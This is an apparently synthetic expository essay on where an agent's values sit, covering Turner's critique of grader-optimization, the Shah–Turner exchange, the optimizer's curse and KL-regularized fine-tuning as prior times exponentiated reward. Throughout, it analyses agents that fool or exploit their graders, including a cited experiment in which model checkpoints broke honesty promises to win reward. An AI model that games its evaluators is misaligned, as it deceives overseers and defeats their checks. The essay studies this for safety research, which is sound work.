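# Biased plan generation and implicit evaluation: what it means that a policy can be written as a prior times exponentiated reward

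## Two places where an agent's values could sit

An agent that plans, whether a person or a computer program, has to think of courses of action and then choose one. Its values can affect which plans it thinks of, or they can serve as a standard for judging finished plans. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what people intend, disagree about how fundamental this difference is. Some think an AI that searches for highly rated plans is dangerous in a way that an AI whose values guide its thinking is not. But a standard result in machine learning lets one rewrite a source of plans that favors some of them as a source without that bias, multiplied by a score. On that reading, a bias in which plans an agent thinks of is already a kind of evaluation.

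### Thinking of plans and choosing between them

Suppose Ruth has a free evening and thinks of three plans: cook for a friend, see a film, or stay in with a novel. She imagines how each would go, likes the dinner best and phones the friend. A plan is a course of action she could carry out, and the plan generator is the part of her mind that produced the three candidates. She would think of other plans on other evenings, so it is convenient to model the generator as a probability distribution over plans, in which seeing a film is fairly likely and taking a night bus to a strange city has a probability close to zero. The grader is the procedure that assigns a numerical score to a plan or its predicted consequences. The score, which machine learning researchers also call a reward, is higher when the plan is better by the standard in use.

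Ruth's policy is the probability distribution over what she ends up doing in this situation. The prior is the distribution over plans before the score has any effect, which in her case is what the generator produces. (For language models, the prior is usually the model before fine-tuning, the later training that adapts it to some purpose.) Someone who read her diary would learn only about the policy. If she never goes to the opera, the reader could not tell whether the idea never occurs to her or occurs to her every week but scores too low to be chosen.

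Psychologists call the first step option generation. *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* points out that an option is a mental representation, so a cinema across the street is not an option for Ruth until she thinks of going there. In *Generating Options and Choosing Between Them Depend on Distinct Forms of Value Representation*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2021) report nine experiments with 3,972 US residents. They found that a few candidates come to mind through stored estimates of value, which take little effort to look up, and that deliberation then chooses among them. So some valuing happens before Ruth compares her options.

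Quintin Pope, a machine learning researcher, drew the same contrast in a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP. He thinks humans have values both as priors over the plans they generate and as "discriminative preferences" they use to rank those plans. Someone wondering how to get their mother out of a burning building thinks of firefighters carrying her to safety. An explosion that hurled her corpse into the street would also get her out, but people don't normally have to reject that plan because it doesn't occur to them.

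Pope's interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that much of what comes to mind is there because it is easy or familiar, which hardly looks like a value. Pope answered that people count a tendency among their values when others encourage it and they endorse it themselves on reflection. For example, a person wants to go on being good, but would not mind a pill that made them better at another programming language than at the one they now prefer. This answer seems fair as far as it goes. It also means that the generator's bias mixes values with habits, so anyone who treats all of it as an evaluation of plans will count habits as values.

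Aronowitz's *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* makes a philosophical case for a similar view, independently of AI alignment. Aronowitz imagines Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now a sincere atheist. When she plans lunch, she still asks herself "should I have meat or dairy?" If she had asked whether to have something spicy, she might have ended up with a different lunch. Aronowitz concludes that Masha still values parts of her old life, because those values survive in how she divides up the possibilities, even though her explicit judgments are secular. Aronowitz limits the argument to agents with limited computation. Under idealized assumptions, the best division of possibilities can be derived from explicit values and expectations about the world, so it adds no values of its own. Aronowitz argues that human thinking does not meet those assumptions.

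### Shard theory

*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), by Pope and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), sets out a theory of how values of this sort could form. In this theory, human values are "shards", influences on decisions that were formed by past reinforcement and are active in some contexts. For example, when a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward circuitry responds, and learning strengthens the thoughts that led up to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. After many such events, the person has a lasting shard that favours friendship and becomes active when friends are around or the person might see them.

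Turner's account of a liking for candy shows what a shard might consist of: perhaps thousands of small rules, such as reaching for candy when it is in view, or making candy a subgoal when hunger is high and a half-formed plan would put candy within reach. A person who lost a fair number of these rules would still like candy, which is why Turner thinks a value need not be perfect to work. The subgoal rule acts while the plan is still taking shape, and the collection as a whole may not return a number that a planner could maximize.

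It is uncertain how well this describes real minds. *Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?* compares the theory with psychology and neuroscience, and finds that its emphasis on context fits what is known about conditioning, but that it omits top-down influences on how the brain learns values. One contributor to the forum thread *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* thinks the theory describes current language models fairly well, but expects it to stop describing systems as they become smarter and more reflective, perhaps because they will come to treat reward itself as the goal. The question about generators and graders doesn't require the whole theory to be right, only that values can influence how plans are made.

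### Grader-optimization

Turner used this picture to criticize a common pattern in proposals for safe AI, in which an actor proposes plans, a grader evaluates them, and the designers train the actor to find plans that the grader rates as highly as possible. Turner named this motivational design grader-optimization in 2022. Suppose the designers want diamonds. On Turner's account, a grader-optimizer values diamonds only as a means to high evaluations, so a plan that exploits an error in the grader to get a high rating serves it as well as a plan that deserves the rating.

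The term "grader-optimization" covers only agents for which the grader's output is the main or only quantity they optimize. Turner added a note in December 2022 to say that it does not mean "optimization that includes a grader". Ruth grades three plans and takes the best, but that does not make her a grader-optimizer. She would be one if her sole aim in life were to find and carry out the evening plan that she would rate highest. Turner objects to this kind of aim in a trained agent, not to grading the agent's behavior during training. The objection is also not about tampering with a physical device, since the grader may be a mathematical function that exists nowhere in the world.

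Turner's main illustration is a mother who wants her son to take school seriously and can change him in one of two ways. She can make him care about doing what she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, or she can make him care about working hard and behaving well. Turner calls the first boy evaluation-child and the second value-child.

While the boys are young, they behave much alike. Then evaluation-child gets better at modelling his mother. She has a crush on the gym teacher and, without noticing, gives slightly higher ratings when her son spends time near him. So evaluation-child studies a little less and spends more time around the gym. Much later, when he is far cleverer, he works out that if he covers a blackboard with a certain string of scribbles and tilts his head at the right angle, his model of his mother returns a rating of ten million, where it used to return eight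 or nine, so this becomes his best plan.

Turner describes value-child's first day at school. The child's friends start talking about a video game, he predicts that the talk will leave him distracted in math class, and he finds an excuse to walk away. He does this because he values working hard. He is not looking for the plan that he would later grade as the most hard-working one imaginable, so he has no use for the scribbles.

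Two agents can thus behave identically as long as the evaluation tracks what it evaluates, which makes them hard to tell apart in practice. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish them in language models. They took checkpoints from an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training, and fine-tuned copies on synthetic documents with opposite accounts of what the grader rewards. A late checkpoint broke an explicit promise of honesty 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty. At an earlier checkpoint the gap was much smaller, 40% against 24%. Present-day training therefore seems able to produce something rather like evaluation-child, at least on some tasks.

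### Why the location is said to matter

Turner's argument depends on upward errors, cases in which a plan's score is higher than its true worth. Every realistic grader makes some. An agent that wants high scores has a reason to look for them, because a plan with a large enough upward error will outscore any accurately graded plan. Turner holds that an agent steered by its values has no such reason. If it values diamonds and can think about its own thinking, it will predict that searching for plans it would overrate would lead to few diamonds, and will put the effort into making diamonds instead. Turner grants that it can still fall for a bad plan by accident.

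The statistical part of this worry is older than the dispute. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that a decision-maker who takes estimates of value at face value and picks the highest should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is right on average, because the highest estimate tends to be one that erred upwards. In *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, Ben-Haim (2019) works through their simplest case, where every option is truly worth zero and each estimate carries independent, normally distributed noise. The winner's estimate exceeds its true worth by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. In general, the winning estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, and the winner's true worth is at most that option's true worth. The overestimate on the winner is therefore at least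 as large as the error on the truly best option, which averages zero.

Under these assumptions the curse grows slowly. With normal noise, even a million equally good options would produce an overestimate of just under five standard deviations, well short of the catastrophe Turner has in mind. A catastrophe requires a grader that is wildly wrong about a few plans and an agent that searches widely enough to find them. Both are plausible for a very capable planner with a huge space of plans, but they are assumptions beyond the curse itself. Smith and Winkler propose tempering high estimates with background expectations about how good the options are likely to be. Turner doubts that this would protect a grader-optimizer, since a wide enough search would also find the flaws in those expectations.

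### Four plans for making diamonds

For example, an agent meant to produce diamonds might have four possible plans. It can mine diamonds, synthesize them, do nothing, or inflate the score, for instance by confusing the human judges until they record an enormous number of diamonds. The figures are illustrative, and the score is accurate for every plan except the last.

| Plan | Prior probability | Score | True worth |
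|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Synthesize | 0.3 | 2 | 2 |
| Do nothing | 0.199 | 0 | 0 |
| Fool the score | 0.001 | 8 | 0 |

A grader-optimizer that can survey all four plans chooses the one that fools the grader and makes no diamonds. An agent that acts on the first plan that comes to mind does better. Its average true worth is 1.1, and it chooses the fooling plan once in a thousand decisions. An agent that works as Ruth does draws three plans independently from the prior and carries out the one with the highest score. Its average true worth rises to about 1.64, because synthesizing is usually among the three plans, while the fooling plan comes up in only about three decisions in a thousand. A flawed grader is therefore useful here, as long as the generator rarely produces the plan it scores wrongly.

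That depends heavily on the 0.001. Compared with a generator that gives each plan a probability of 0.25, the prior doubles the chance of mining and divides the chance of fooling the score by 250. These factors look like scores for the plans, with a decent one for mining and a terrible one for deception. A formula converts such factors into scores and back. Pope came close to the same idea later in the AXRP interview, when describing ordinary reinforcement learning as sampling from a distribution of behavior conditional on high reward.

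Value-child never thought of the blackboard scribbles, so he never considered them and marked them down. But if values bias which plans an agent generates, the formula can make that bias look like a form of grading, with his failure to think of the scribbles amounting to a very low grade for them.

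## The disputed planning loop, line by line

In an appendix to *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*, Turner wrote a short program sketching how an agent like value-child might plan. The essay argues that an AI could make plenty of diamonds without a flawless standard for judging plans. The program is meant to describe a values-executing agent, whose choices depend on the valued thing itself (here diamonds) and not on a grader's verdict about it. Turner calls the sketch preliminary and thinks it leaves a lot out, but it is more exact than the story of the two boys. It soon led to a dispute about whether it describes the design Turner favors or the one Turner opposes.

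### What the program does

Shortened, and with two mistakes corrected, the program runs like this:

```
plan = do nothing
best = shard(predict(plan))

repeat:
    draw five possible changes to plan
    for each change:
        candidate = plan with that change
        rating = shard(predict(candidate))
        if rating > best:
            plan = candidate
            best = rating
            go back to "repeat"
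    carry out plan
    stop if finished
```

The agent starts with a plan to do nothing. Its world model predicts the plan's consequences, and the diamond shard rates them. The plan generator, which Turner calls a generative model, then draws five possible changes to the plan. The agent considers them in turn and keeps the first one that the shard rates above the current plan. It repeats this process with the improved plan until none of the five changes is an improvement, then carries out the current plan. Carrying out a plan can itself involve thinking. The plan might be to look for diamonds nearby, or to run a different kind of search over ways to improve diamond synthesis.

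Turner's original contains two evident slips, neither of which matters to the dispute. First, it builds the modified plan but then sends the old one to the world model. An agent that followed this literally would compare the old plan's rating with itself, never find an improvement, and end up doing nothing. The second, smaller slip comes after an improvement, when the instruction Turner uses would move on to the next of the same five changes, although the comment beside it makes clear that the agent should draw new ones.

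Suppose we run the four diamond plans from the earlier example through this loop. For simplicity, assume that each change replaces the whole plan with one drawn from the prior, and that the agent stops after carrying out one plan. If the shard rates plans by their true worth, the agent ends up synthesizing diamonds about 89% of the time and mining them nearly all the rest of the time. The plans it chooses have an average true worth of 1.89, compared with 1.1 for an agent that acts on the first plan it draws. It never settles on the plan that fools the score, because a plan that makes no diamonds is rated no higher than doing nothing.

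The program doesn't quite fit the essay around it. Turner argues that maximizing a value is a "type error", a programmer's term for applying an operation to the wrong kind of object. On this view, a liking for candy need not even rank its outputs. Yet the program compares two ratings and keeps the higher one, so the diamond shard must at least be able to rank consequences. The shard also only rates consequences. The generator belongs to the world model, and no line shows how a liking for diamonds would affect the changes it draws, so if values are supposed to shape which plans an agent thinks of, the program omits this.

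### An ordinary optimizer?

The program surprised Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind. It looked to him like a "bog-standard consequentialist", meaning an agent that picks actions by their predicted results. The generator's only purpose seemed to be to produce changes that the diamond shard would rate highly, and the loop kept the changes that the shard did rate highly. So he asked why this wasn't an actor optimizing a grader's output.

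Shah asked Turner whether the generator and loop together are a grader-optimizer. If they are, Shah argued, Turner has described one that could plausibly work. If they are not, Turner should be able to explain why and say what change to the program would turn it into one.

Turner could point out that the agent looks at only a handful of plans at a time, whereas the grader-optimizer in the blackboard story searches everything it can imagine. Shah had already answered this in a comment on an earlier essay of Turner's. Considering two or three plans gives no safety in itself, he argued, because they are presumably not random plans, and one has to ask how the agent generated them. He went through four possible answers:

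- The agent might consider only plans close to ones that people or AIs have tried before, so that their results are fairly predictable. Shah thought this would help for a while, but that people would eventually want very novel plans.
- The plans might come from a safe subset. Then someone has to say what the subset is and why the agent's plans would fall inside it.
- The agent's values might select the plans. But its training might have given it subtly wrong values.
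- Perhaps nothing selects the plans very strongly. In that case the agent probably isn't very capable.

These answers rest on a general argument that an AI's plans, however it thinks, have to be very strongly selected to achieve much, and that strong selection for a slightly wrong target leads to bad outcomes. An agent that aims at evaluations goes wrong when it tricks the evaluator, and an agent with learned values goes wrong when those values differ from the ones people wanted. Shah complained that Turner had described the danger of tricking the evaluator but ignored that of wrong values, so nobody could tell from the essays which design was better.

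The diamond example supports him on the narrower point. A generator that combined instructions at random would almost never produce a working mining plan. If a generator proposes mining half the time, most of the selection has happened before the shard rates any plan, so it makes sense to ask what trained the generator to do that.

### Using a grader and aiming at its output

In reply, Turner distinguished using a grader from thinking about one. The diamond agent uses its shard to favor or disfavor a plan, whereas a grader-optimizer makes plans about the grader's output. Turner suggested that replacing the diamond shard with a "diamond shard-shard", a value about the diamond shard's output rather than about diamonds, would turn the program into a grader-optimizer.

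Turner also compared planning to gradient descent, the training method that repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters in the direction that most reduces its error. Turner thought that lowering the error step by step is very different from picking at random among the settings with the lowest possible error, even if one could say that the only point of each step is to lower the error. Shah thought that picking at random was a decent first approximation to gradient descent. Turner answered with an example from Pope, knowledge distillation, in which a small network learns from a larger one's outputs. If ordinary training already found the lowest error a small network could reach, distillation could not lower it further. Turner concluded that the details of a process matter, and that one can't sum up a planner as something that tries to make its evaluations come out high.

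That seems right about gradient descent, and it also applies to the loop, since a planner that keeps the first improvement it finds can easily miss the highest-rated plan. But it doesn't yet define the difference between the two designs. Turner admitted to being "somewhat confused" about exactly where that difference lay, tried several definitions in the same reply, and doubted that any of them was sufficient.

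Shah then wrote out what the suggested replacement would do. With the diamond shard, the program queries the number of diamonds in a plan's predicted consequences. With the shard-shard, it queries the diamond grader's output in those consequences. Both versions choose plans by the output of a predictive model, and since the rest of the planner stays the same, the second searches no harder for flaws than the first. So the shard-shard is worse only if the diamond grader is bad at noticing when a plan would trick it. A grader that could think about the plan, and that gave low ratings to plans that would get it tricked or replaced, might work out fine.

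The two did agree that the replacement can change what the agent does. Shah gave the example of a plan to search the evaluator for an arithmetic error that would make its output jump to infinity. Turner's original agent would reject this plan because it predicts that the plan would produce no diamonds. An agent that rates plans by what its evaluator will later report might well carry the plan out. Shah blamed this on a bad evaluator, since a good one would give low ratings to plans to look for its own errors. He thought this was not an objection to evaluators in general, just as an agent with bad values is not an objection to values.

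He treated a change to the generator separately, such as replacing the five samples with a direct search for the highest-rated plan. That would make a plan that fools the evaluator more likely to turn up because the agent would be considering different plans, not because it had become a different kind of agent. (Wei Dai, another participant in these discussions, had a related worry about wider search.) If the diamond loop uses the flawed score from the earlier example instead of true worth, it ends on the fooling plan in about seven decisions in a thousand. If it draws 5,000 changes in each round instead of five, with the same flawed score, it ends there more than 99% of the time.

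Shah asked for a definition of grader-optimizers that met three conditions. It should include the agents that several existing safety proposals might produce, such as approval-directed agents, which take the action they expect an overseer to rate most highly. It should exclude Turner's program. And it should imply a high chance of disaster for the agents it includes, for a reason that doesn't apply equally to values-executing agents. He thought Turner needed all three conditions to hold to argue that researchers should prefer shard theory to those proposals.

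He suggested two possible marks of a grader-optimizer himself. The first is that its grader is "complicit", meaning that it approves of plans to trick it. This excludes Turner's program but leaves approval-directed agents undecided, since whether they qualify depends on what their overseer approves of. The second is that its planner thinks about the grader. But Turner expects sophisticated values-executing agents to think about their own values to protect them, so their planners would think about the grader too.

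Turner relies heavily on that last ability, which is supposed to keep a diamond-valuing agent from looking for plans that would fool it. A commenter on Turner's earlier essay *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* made the same point about an agent that searches all plans for the one with the highest rating. Such an agent predicts the results of running each plan, but never the results of using a particular method to generate plans. If it did, it would predict that an exhaustive search would find a plan that fools its grader, and it would drop the method.

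Turner's program partly allows for this, because a plan can be to run a search, and the shard can then rate that search by the diamonds it is likely to lead to. But the generator supplies the five changes at the start of each round without any such check. In the program as written, reflection protects the agent only from searches it plans to run, which do not include the main loop.

### Two parts that training shapes together

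Shah's comparison kept the generator fixed and changed only the grader. Turner came to see this as the mistake, and later apologized for having suggested it. An animal-welfare activist grades plans by how happy the animals will be, and a businessman by how well the firm will do. They also think of different plans to begin with, because years of caring about different things have given them different experience to learn from and tuned their planning differently. Turner concluded that an agent can't combine just any generator with any grader. The two can be separated in theory, but in practice one has to consider them together to predict what the agent will do.

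The same goes for the diamond agents. Suppose one agent was reinforced for getting a diamond grader to output high numbers. Turner expects it to have learned tricks and knowledge about that grader, and to come up freely with plans such as studying how the grader works. An agent reinforced for making diamonds has no such history. It might come across a plan that fools its own shard, but Turner would be surprised if it came up with a plan to attack that shard.

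To see how much this could matter in the loop, suppose training on the flawed score has raised the generator's probability of proposing the fooling plan from 0.001 to 0.2 and lowered the probabilities of the other three plans in proportion.

| Generator's probability of the fooling plan | What the loop uses to rate plans | Chance of ending on the fooling plan | Average true worth |
|---|---|---|---|
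| 0.001 | True worth | 0 | 1.89 |
| 0.001 | Flawed score | 0.7% | 1.88 |
| 0.2 | True worth | 0 | 1.83 |
| 0.2 | Flawed score | 80% | 0.37 |

Changing only the grader or only the generator makes hardly any difference here, but changing both is disastrous. Turner in effect claims that training tends to change both, because the reinforcement that makes an agent care about a score also teaches it which plans raise the score. This is plausible. In the experiment by Højmark and colleagues, the behavior of a later o3 checkpoint depended much more on what the model believed its grader rewarded, which fits Turner's claim, though the experiment measured the model's actions and not the plans it considered.

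However, the 0.2 figure is invented, and the table assumes that an agent trained to value diamonds has a perfectly accurate idea of them. Shah would not accept that assumption.

### The appeal to training history

Shah didn't really disagree with any of this, but he couldn't see how it helped. If the danger comes from how training tuned the generator, then anyone arguing that one design is safer has to explain which events in training earned reinforcement and how those events came about. Turner's essays had instead compared the two kinds of motivation after they had formed.

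So he asked again, as he had in his first comment, how the mother got value-child and not "almost-value-child", a boy who values taking on hard challenges and therefore keeps signing up for more difficult courses while his grades fall.

The same thing could happen with diamonds. A trainer might mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones, reward the agent for a plan that produced them, and so strengthen a shard that favors pictures. Or the agent might get its early rewards while thinking about pretty, transparent rocks, which would strengthen a shard that favors those. Such thoughts led to diamonds during training, but the agent might later fill the universe with clear quartz. Either shard would fit into Turner's program without changing the code. The agent would still reflect on its plans and avoid fooling itself about quartz, but it would make no diamonds.

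Turner holds that values don't have to be perfect, since a liking for candy can survive the loss of some of its rules. Even a shard that controlled all of a person's decisions whenever they saw one particular QR code would probably make little difference to their life. Shah had never required perfection, and he accepted that a value can survive losing one rule. He was worried about a shard that works well but is about the wrong thing. The candy example is no evidence about that case, so his objection seems to stand on this point.

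Turner's better argument compares the two designs when training instills exactly the intended motivation. An agent that values diamonds will then try to make diamonds, but an actor that wants high evaluations will still try to fool the grader if it can, even if the grader cares about diamonds. So both designs need training to instill the intended motivation, but grader-optimization also needs a grader that the actor can't exploit. Charles Foster, who defended this argument in a long exchange with Shah, thought the important question was what an agent's choices ultimately depend on.

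Shah agreed that the argument was valid as far as it went, and that arguments of this form are usually a good guide. But he thought both difficulties arose because people find it hard to evaluate an AI's plans accurately. If trainers could tell real diamonds from pictures well enough to instill the right value, they could probably also build a grader that was hard to fool. He called this reasoning very loose and noted that perhaps an 80% solution would be good enough to instill values, while a grader under attack would need one that was better than 99%.

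Much of the dispute depends on whether learned values tolerate mistakes in training much better than a grader tolerates mistakes in use. If they do, Turner's design is safer, even though both designs depend on people's ability to judge plans. Turner thinks they do, because an agent with roughly the right values has no reason to make them worse. Shah thinks an agent will pursue a slightly wrong value as hard as a right one. Neither had measurements to settle the question.

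Near the end of the exchange with Shah about the program, Turner tried to write down how difficult each of them thought the two designs were. Turner thought instilling the intended motivation would be very, very hard in a grader-optimizer and moderate to hard in a values-executing agent. Turner also thought getting good results from that motivation would be extremely hard for the grader-optimizer and hard for the values-executing agent. Turner guessed that Shah would answer "hard" in every case except getting good results from a grader-optimizer, which Shah would call very hard.

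Turner also thought they had resolved a good deal, since they now seemed to agree that the program was not a grader-optimizer and that approval-directed agents were. Shah disagreed, because he still had no coherent concept that classified the two that way. In the exchange with Foster, he accepted that the designs differ but found it unclear which was more promising. If he had to choose, he would use a grader-optimizer for tasks where people don't yet know what they want, such as getting help with philosophy to figure that out.

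### Byrnes's two claims

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, thought that Turner's essays conflated two claims. One is that part of a mind lists plans and another part grades them. The other is that the mind's model of the world also includes a representation of its own grader, and that its high-scoring plans are the ones in which the represented grader gives a high grade.

Byrnes roughly identifies the grader in people with the feeling that something is a good idea. On that reading, "people grade their plans" is almost a tautology, since it only means that they do what they feel motivated to do. That people aim at the grade is a further claim, and it is often false. Byrnes thinks it describes hedonists, who think about how to get good feelings about their own thoughts and do whatever leads to those feelings. Ruth chose dinner with a friend because it felt like a good idea, without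 looking for the plan that would give her the strongest possible feeling of having had a good idea.

This fits Turner's program well. The program has a grader, as Shah said, but the grader rates predictions about diamonds. Replacing the diamond shard with the shard-shard would put the agent's own grader into the world model it plans with, and make the agent aim for the grade. Turner replied to Byrnes that he had kept expecting to find a disagreement but hadn't found one. He had never meant that an AI should have no grader in its mind.

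Byrnes did not think this made Turner's design safe. He thought there were obvious reasons why powerful reinforcement learning might turn a mind that grades its plans into one that aims at the grades, although he did not consider this inevitable. He also suspected that Turner's real objection was to simple, unchanging graders that score only consequences and are applied to an enormous range of strange plans. A grader made of a billion learned patterns could lose a few of them and still work much as before, just as a liking for candy can.

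A programmer who wants diamonds can train an AI to value diamonds as the AI understands them, or to maximize diamonds as a grader understands them. Either understanding can differ from the programmer's. If an AI with a slightly different idea of diamonds finds a clever new way to make them, the programmer may think it has exploited an error, even though there is no error by the AI's own understanding. Byrnes said that Turner's design only moves this conflict out of view.

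### What a formal equivalence would have to show

Turner already accepts that a values-executing agent grades its plans, so showing that a generator's bias can be rewritten as a score would not be enough to prove Shah right. To support Shah's side, the equivalence would have to show that selection by a biased generator carries the same risks as selection by a grader when both favor the same plans equally strongly. Then it would not matter for safety where in the agent the selection happened, only how strong it was and how far its target was from what people wanted.

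To refute Turner's side, an argument would have to defeat the premise that the generator and the grader are not interchangeable. It would need to show that moving all of the generator's bias into the score would produce an agent that comes up with and carries out the same plans as the original, even in situations that neither agent met in training and when both have more time to search. Otherwise Turner could accept the formula and still expect the agent with the neutral generator to be the one that finds the blackboard scribbles.

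## How a prior and a score combine into a policy

Suppose the diamond agent tends to think of some plans more than others, rates some plans above others, and incurs a penalty for departing from its usual tendencies. The standard formula for how often it should choose each plan multiplies the prior, which is how likely the agent is to think of that plan, by an exponential function of the plan's score. Engineers make the same trade-off when they fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning (RL), which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn high reward. The penalty keeps the model close to the fluent text it has already learned to write.

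### The trade-off

Write p(x) for the prior probability of plan x, q(x) for its probability under some policy, and r(x) for its score. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the prior:

```
KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log( q(x) / p(x) )
```

Here Σ means a sum over all plans and log is the natural logarithm. The formula takes the logarithm of the factor by which the policy changes each plan's prior probability, then averages these logarithms using the policy's probabilities. An agent that always synthesizes diamonds raises that plan's probability from 0.3 to 1, so its divergence is log(1/0.3), or 1.20. An agent that always fools the score has a divergence of log(1/0.001), or 6.91, because the prior probability of that plan is only 0.001.

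The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. This follows because log t is at most t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = p(x)/q(x) and averaging over q shows that −KL(q‖p) is at most Σ p(x) − Σ q(x) = 1 − 1 = 0. The divergence isn't an ordinary distance, because swapping the two distributions usually changes its value.

The agent wants a high expected score and a low divergence, so it maximizes

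```
J(q) = Σ q(x) r(x) − β KL(q‖p)
```

The number β is the price of moving one unit of divergence away from the prior.

### Finding the best policy

The trick is to move the score inside the logarithm. Since r(x)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(x)/β), the objective becomes

```
J(q) = −β Σ q(x) [ log( q(x) / p(x) ) − r(x)/β ]
     = −β Σ q(x) log( q(x) / [ p(x) exp(r(x)/β) ] )
```

The products p(x) exp(r(x)/β) look almost like a probability distribution, but they add up to some number Z instead of 1. Dividing them by Z gives the tilted distribution, p*:

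```
Z     = Σ p(x) exp(r(x)/β)
p*(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z
```

So each product equals Z times p*(x). Substituting this into the objective and taking Z out of the logarithm gives

```
J(q) = −β KL(q‖p*) + β log Z
```

The term β log Z doesn't depend on the policy q, so the only way to raise the objective is to reduce the divergence between q and p*. The divergence reaches its minimum of zero when q equals p*, so the best policy is p*, the prior times the exponentiated score, divided by Z. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives essentially this proof.

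The last line also shows that any other policy's J falls short of the maximum by exactly β times the policy's divergence from p*. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) therefore recommends J for comparing training methods. If two methods share a prior, a reward and a β, the one with the higher J has come closer to p*, even if Z can't be calculated.

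### The four plans

With four plans, Z is easy to calculate.

| Plan | Prior | exp(score) | Prior × exp(score) | Policy at β = 1 | Policy at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | 0.5 | 2.718 | 1.359 | 0.201 | 0.435 |
| Synthesize | 0.3 | 7.389 | 2.217 | 0.328 | 0.431 |
| Do nothing | 0.199 | 1 | 0.199 | 0.029 | 0.105 |
| Fool the score | 0.001 | 2,981 | 2.981 | 0.441 | 0.029 |

At β = 1, the products add up to Z = 6.756, and dividing each product by Z gives the policy. Its objective is log 6.756, or 1.91, which is higher than the objective for following the prior unchanged (1.11), always fooling the score (1.09) or always synthesizing (0.80). At β = 2, we halve the scores before exponentiating them, and Z falls to 1.893.

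Z cancels out of the ratio between two plans' probabilities. Under the prior, fooling the score is 300 times less likely than synthesizing. The fooling plan scores 6 points higher. At β = 1, this multiplies its relative odds by e⁶, about 403, making it 1.34 times as likely as synthesizing. At β = 2, the factor is only e³, about 20, and the fooling plan remains 15 times less likely.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses such ratios to find the β at which two outputs become equally likely. This β is the difference between their scores divided by the difference between the logarithms of their prior probabilities. In the diamond example, synthesizing becomes more likely than mining when β falls below 1.96, and fooling the score becomes more likely than synthesizing when β falls below 1.05. A modest change in β can therefore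 change which plan the agent carries out most often.

As β grows without limit, r(x)/β approaches zero for every plan, each exponential approaches 1, and the policy approaches the prior. At β = 10 the agent already mines 49% of the time and fools the score 0.2% of the time. As β shrinks towards zero, the probability of the plan with the highest score approaches 1, as long as its prior probability is above zero. At β = 0.5 the agent fools the score 99.8% of the time.

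If several plans tie for the highest score, using a tiny KL penalty can give a different result from using none. Dymetman studies rewards that are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, as in much training on mathematics. With no KL penalty, every policy that produces only correct answers is equally good, including one that always gives the same answer. With a tiny penalty, the optimal policy is close to the original model restricted to correct answers, with their relative probabilities unchanged.

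### The Bayesian reading

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as Bayes' rule. The rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then rescales the results to add up to one. In their reading, the original language model is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and the ideal fine-tuned model is the posterior, the distribution one should hold given the evidence.

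This is Bayes' rule in the strict sense only if exp(r(x)) is a probability, so no reward can be above zero. Korbak and colleagues introduce a yes-or-no variable called optimality, which is "yes" for a text x with probability exp(r(x)). If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, then the posterior is the original model's distribution over texts, given that they are inoffensive.

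The diamond scores are too high for this, so we subtract 8 from each. This doesn't change the policy, because it divides Z and all four products by the same number. At β = 1, the probability of counting as optimal is now 1 for the fooling plan, 0.0025 for synthesizing and 0.0009 for mining. A plan drawn from the prior counts as optimal with probability 0.002266. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an optimal plan is the fooling plan is 0.001 × 1 / 0.002266, or 0.441, as before.

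The arithmetic in the Bayesian reading is exact, but the evidence it conditions on is made up. Nobody has observed that the agent's plan is optimal, and 0.0025 is not the probability of any real event given that the agent synthesizes diamonds. The reading is most informative when the reward really is the logarithm of a probability, as with inoffensive text. Otherwise, it gives no independent reason to exponentiate the score.

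A language model can write so many texts that nobody can add up Z or calculate the posterior directly. Statisticians often handle this problem with variational inference, adjusting a manageable distribution to minimize its KL divergence from the posterior. Maximizing J adjusts the policy in the same way, so Korbak and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning with a KL penalty is variational inference.

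They also think it useful to separate choosing a target distribution from approximating it. A fine-tuned model can misbehave because the target was wrong or because training didn't reach it. A target can also be reached without fine-tuning, for example by sampling from the original model and drawing again whenever an output is unacceptable.

### Collapse, and the word "RL"

Korbak and colleagues use this reading to argue that reward maximization is the wrong way to think about fine-tuning. Without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the text with the highest reward, or on several texts if they tie. They call this distribution collapse. Neither better exploration nor a perfect reward would prevent it. They would not want a model that wrote only one text, even if that text really were the best.

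This argument is good for a model of text but weaker for an agent choosing what to do. If Ruth knows that dinner with a friend is the best plan for her evening, she gains nothing by staying in with a novel one time in five. Korbak and colleagues accept in a footnote that someone who wants a translation or a summary may care only about the best one, but argue that a full distribution is still useful, partly because it shows how uncertain the model is.

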